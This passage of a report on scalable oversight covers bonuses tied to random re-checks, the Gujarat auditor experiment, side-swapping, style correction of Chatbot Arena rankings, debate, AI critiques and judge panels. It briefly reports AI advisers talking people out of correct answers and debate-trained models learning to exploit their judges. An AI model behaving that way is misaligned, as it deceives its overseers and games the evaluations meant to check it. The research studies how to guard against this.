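Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme, in which a trusted evaluator re-checks a random sample of the work. People earn a bonus for agreeing with the re-check and a flat amount for work that isn't re-checked. Honest effort then pays regardless of what other evaluators do, because their verdicts no longer affect anyone else's pay. Gao and colleagues proved that adding peer prediction increases the number of re-checks needed, for every suitable peer-prediction formula they knew of. They also report that a scheme like the simpler one worked well over three years of peer grading in a large class.

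The developer can work out the bonus it needs. If it re-checks a share r of the items, and careful work raises the chance of agreeing with the re-check by g, the bonus B has to satisfy:

r × g × B > cost of the extra effort

Suppose an evaluator gives up $2 of other earnings to examine an answer properly, and doing so raises her chance of agreeing with the re-checker from 60% to 90%. If the re-checker reviews 20% of items, the bonus for agreement must exceed about $33 to make the careful work worthwhile. A careful evaluator would earn it on 18% of items, so it would cost the developer about $6 per item, plus the re-checker's time.

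In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a system of this kind on professional auditors. They ran a large field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where the law required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its own auditor and typically paid about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit cost more than that, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

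The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with several changes:

- They chose each factory's auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

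Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out if they didn't.

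Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy added to the improvement in the second year. The pay formula was also well suited to reducing bias. It averaged the differences between the two sets of readings across nine pollutants, so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low, but errors that all favoured the factory could not offset each other.

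The auditors already knew how to measure pollution and had a financial reason to misreport it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that changing who pays professionals and checking their work can reduce deliberate or careless misreporting. It is weaker evidence about mistakes that people don't know they are making. The engineers also had instruments, whereas someone who re-checks a legal memo has only her own judgement. If she likes confident prose as much as the first evaluator did, they will both earn the bonus for the same mistake. She needs more time and access to the sources, and she shouldn't be told the first verdict.

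Companies that choose and pay the outside testers of their models are in much the same position as the factories. A regulator or industry body could instead collect fees from developers, assign testers at random and have others repeat some of the tests. This would remove the testers' reason to please a particular client, though nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI testing.

### What each task allows

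The best available comparison depends on what the evaluator is judging.

| Task | What the bonus can depend on | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | Hidden tests | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Checking facts, screening transcripts | Gold questions with planted errors | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Grading legal memos or research reports | Random re-checks by specialists with more time | Errors the specialists share |
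| Choosing the preferred answer | Consistency checks, or a truth serum with many raters | A steady liking for length or polish |
| Red-teaming | Whether someone else can reproduce the failure | Failures nobody looked for |

Ratings of catastrophic risk fit none of these rows well, but a developer can ask its specialists for predictions that it can check later. Before a laboratory trial like the one in which novices attempted virus-related tasks, the developer could ask how many novices will succeed with and without AI, then pay for the answers under a scoring rule once the results are in. That would reward specialists for judging novices realistically, which the virologists in that study failed to do. The specialists would still have to judge how much the novices' success matters for the risk of a real attack, without any payment for accuracy.

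## Which procedures reduce the bias that expertise and pay leave behind?

Two evaluators with the same bias can both earn a bonus for the same mistake, so developers also need procedures that change what evaluators see or how their verdicts are used. Most of these procedures address only one bias. For example, swapping the sides of two answers cancels a preference for the left-hand answer but not a preference for long answers.

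### Hiding names, swapping sides and shuffling queues

Hiding which system wrote an answer removes any bias that comes from the system's name. Similarly, hiding who gave a mark would have stopped the Greek teachers from deferring more to a harsh mark from an AI than to one from a colleague, but most of their error appeared whether the mark was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's.

Evaluators may also guess the source from the writing. Some people who edit AI prose every day recognise it almost without fail, and a rater who compares chatbots for a living may recognise a particular model. Si and colleagues reduced this problem by having a model rewrite all the research proposals in one style. This works only when the evaluators aren't judging style.

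A developer can cancel raters' preference for one side by collecting verdicts on each pair in both orders. Suppose raters would choose answer A 60% of the time without that preference, and whichever answer is on the left gains 8 percentage points. A then wins 68% of the time on the left and 52% on the right, which averages to the correct 60%. This doubles the cost, and the bias may be too small to justify it. For example, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and found that the first model in each pair won 49.9% of the time.

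Swapping the order of the outputs can help even when a judge has almost no position bias. Soumik asked one such AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a verdict in each order and recorded a tie when the two conflicted. Its agreement with human preferences rose by 4.7 percentage points, probably because ties replaced inconsistent verdicts.

Shuffling the queue separately for each rater reduces sequence effects. In the translation study by Mathur and colleagues, most of the error caused by the previous translation would have averaged out if each crowd worker had seen the translations in a different order. Shuffling doesn't stop raters from becoming more lenient during a shift, but it spreads the leniency evenly across the systems they rate.

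Developers can have evaluators record their own verdict before seeing an AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that works this way but does not measure the effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier evidence that deciding first can reduce over-reliance on AI.

However, people can still abandon a verdict after recording it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge a claim about COVID-19 and then question an AI adviser that argued for one side. In 140 sessions, the person started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. In about half of those, the person ended up choosing the wrong answer. The adviser had three rounds to make its case, so a grade on a screen would probably change fewer correct verdicts. The developer can also use the first verdicts to measure how often the AI talks people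 out of correct ones.

### Scoring accuracy separately from style

A rubric can have separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language, so that good writing can't make up for false statements. Wu and Aji tried this on their answers with planted errors. The table shows how many rating points a correct answer lost when they halved its length.

| | Crowd workers | Graduates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
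| One overall verdict | 121 | 133 | 386 |
| Verdict on accuracy alone | 93 | 140 | 42 |

Scoring each criterion separately greatly improved GPT-4's judgements. It rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one when it gave a single verdict, but rated the short answer 165 points higher when it judged accuracy alone.

Crowd workers improved very little when they gave separate scores. Even when they judged only accuracy, they rated a short answer with several major errors within 8 points of a short correct one. The graduates were much better at penalising errors, but separate scores didn't weaken their preference for long answers.

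Raters who score accuracy separately still have to find the false statements themselves, which may be why separate scoring didn't help the crowd workers. Wu and Aji also asked GPT-4 about each quality in a separate query but had people rate all three in one task, so a rater's general impression could affect every score. A developer could have some people score accuracy and others score language, but Wu and Aji didn't test that.

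Soumik's largest improvement, 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, came from combining a five-part rubric with step-by-step reasoning and swapped order. The result doesn't show how much the rubric contributed, and it may not apply to people.

### Correcting for length and formatting

A developer who already has the verdicts can estimate how much length and formatting influenced them, then subtract that influence. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this in 2024 for a popular site that ranks models by users' votes. They started from the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that developers also use to fit reward models, and added a term for style:

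P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θA − θB + β·x]))

Here θA and θB are the two models' ratings, x is the difference in length or formatting between their answers, and β is the weight that voters seem to give that difference. If there are several features, each has its own x and β, and the products are added. A regression estimates the ratings and weights together. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra words matter much more when both answers are short than when both are long.

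For *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots without knowing which was which. In the second round of voting, the correction's estimated weights were 0.39 per standard deviation of length and 0.22 per standard deviation of the number of list items.

Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of votes, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer and have one standard deviation more list items. Then:

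- The raw result corresponds to θA − θB + β·x = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.
- Subtracting 0.39 for length leaves about 0.45, which is a win rate of 61%.
- Subtracting another 0.22 for lists leaves 0.23, which is a win rate of 56%.

The correction removes more than two-thirds of A's lead, but the weights are uncertain. The weights from the first round of voting, 0.17 and 0.29, would give a corrected win rate of 59%.

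The correction changed one of the study's main results. In the first round, people rated NVIDIA's own chatbot 21 points above the best one trained by an agent, which implies a win rate of 53%. After the correction, the two were level.

Correcting for length may also remove real differences in quality. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer than one that doesn't, and the explanation may also make it better. Li and colleagues warn that their method can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. An experiment that changes length on purpose, like the one Yang and colleagues ran on legal drafts, comes closer to separating them.

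Zilinskas and colleagues looked for signs of this problem. Correcting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. If the correction removed only bias, the new ranking might agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. But among the 38 models scored on a broad index of such tests, the ranking's correlation with the index fell from 0.72 to 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and to 0.64 after the full correction. These differences are too uncertain to show that the correction made the ranking worse, and such tests measure ability rather than how useful an answer is. Still, the results give developers reason to publish both rankings, as the researchers advise.

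Statistical correction also covers only the features that someone thought to measure. In 2025, Arena, which runs the voting site, extended the method to emoji and positive tone. Invented citations and misplaced confidence would be much harder to count. Correcting a ranking also doesn't correct the votes. After the agents in *RSI Arena* received people's votes for further training, the median length of one of their chatbots' answers grew from 61 to 508 tokens (pieces of words). A developer who trains on such votes would need to correct the reward model as well.

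### Debate between models

None of these procedures helps an evaluator who can't tell which of two answers is true. One proposal, called debate, has two AI models argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them. It depends on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

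*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. The debaters had read a short story and could quote from it, while the judges had to answer questions about it without reading it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and software to mark which of their quotations were genuine.

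Later experiments didn't hide a text from the judges. Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often people chose the right answer. Where two figures appear under "without help", the first is for people who then had an adviser and the second for those who then saw a debate.

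| | Without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

People did 9 or 10 points better with a debate than with one adviser, except with the GPT-4 debaters of 2023. In the 2026 experiment, the groups were so small that the gap could be due to chance. The comparison also makes debate look better than it would against an ordinary AI assistant, which would be right more than half of the time.

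Compared with no help, debate improved judges' accuracy much more in the story experiments than in the later ones. The story judges had almost no information, so even a dishonest debater could give them something useful by quoting the text. In the 2026 experiment, debate raised people's accuracy from below chance to only slightly above it.

Debate did help people with mainstream views about COVID-19 keep their correct answers. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser.

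Michael and colleagues also examined why judges still made mistakes. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate too early. In 46%, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. More patient judges and better debaters might avoid many of these errors.

Stronger models could also be better at misleading the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate and three other forms of oversight worked less well as the overseen system became stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that models trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. That study used AI judges, but models could exploit people's preference for confident arguments in the same way.

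None of the human experiments tested specialists in the subject under debate. A tax lawyer judging a tax question already knows much of what a good debater would tell her, so she may gain less from the debate than these judges did.

### AI critiques and evidence

A critique lists possible faults in an answer, and checking a suspected fault is often easier than finding one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more flaws in answers when they had AI critiques.

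McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested whether a model's critiques help professional evaluators review code. OpenAI's contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. Their reviews were more complete when they started from a critique by CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code, than when they worked alone. The assisted reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own critiques. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so they may not have looked hard for bugs it had missed.

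CriticGPT also checked answers that one rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, contractors who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Second raters who saw no critique did so for 6% of flawless-rated answers. The gap partly reflects selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. McAleese and colleagues warn that critiques can remove some human biases and add others. If the critic consistently misses a fault, all the evaluators could miss it too.

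Source-checking tools can avoid some of this bias by showing evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of sentences, while people's majority verdicts were right about 80.6%. But people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found.

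But as the raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and versions of the tool that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether its tool still helps.

The gains were also smaller on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model got right, but did not rise significantly on those it got wrong.

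Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller parts and asked people to answer the parts the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't rise on tests of whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suspect this is because the parts covered what a conversation was about, not whether anyone was lying.

### Training people to resist bias

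Training is meant to change the evaluator rather than the task. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about several biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes). The game, which gave people practice and personal feedback, reduced the biases by roughly 30% or more immediately afterwards and by more than 20% at least two months later. The video had a smaller effect, which also lasted.

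A test right after a lesson may measure only whether people remember the lesson, so Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether the training carried over to other work in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). Graduate students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to their training. Those who had already played the training game were significantly less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the initial hypothesis. The course timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first, so the comparison is slightly weaker than a randomised trial.

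The training transferred to a new setting, but the bias tested there was one the training had covered. Neither study involved AI outputs. Similar training might help an evaluator who has to judge an answer after seeing someone else's score. It would be much less likely to stop her from preferring long answers unless it covered length, and it couldn't teach her the law she needs to spot an invented statute. A developer could make the training more relevant by showing evaluators pairs of answers from their own work where their verdict changed after the sides were swapped or the shorter answer was padded.

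### When more evaluators help

Averaging removes noise but not a shared bias, and the same is true of voting. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If K judges have the same error rate and their errors have correlation ρ, the panel is worth K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges. Fifteen judges are worth about six if ρ is 0.1, but fewer than two if ρ is 0.5. Adding more judges can never make the panel worth more than 1/ρ independent judges.

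Adding more AI judges to a panel often improves accuracy only slightly, because the judges tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from one model and about 0.7 for another. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated 82 of 83 errors that a different kind of AI judge had made with high confidence. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge.

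A panel can make very few errors when its members look for different clues. The majority vote of the five people who were good at spotting AI articles was wrong on one of the 300 articles. If their individual errors had been fully independent, it would have been wrong on about two.

Discussion can undo that advantage. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, individuals were right about 61% of the time after watching debates. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time and confidence-weighted votes 65.3%, so most of the improvement over participants' first answers came from the debates. Discussion afterwards made no difference to accuracy.

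Discussion did more harm than good on three-judge panels of identical AI models. A judge who was right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while one who was wrong and outnumbered adopted it only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel was made up of different models. A developer should therefore collect every verdict before the evaluators talk to each other.

Combining human and AI judgments doesn't always improve accuracy much. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. The AI was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person.

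A second tax lawyer grading the same answers may therefore add less than someone who knows no tax law but edits AI prose every day and checks every citation. The developer can test this by giving the same gold questions to a pair of tax lawyers and to a pair made up of one tax lawyer and one such editor, then counting how often both evaluators in each pair miss the same error.
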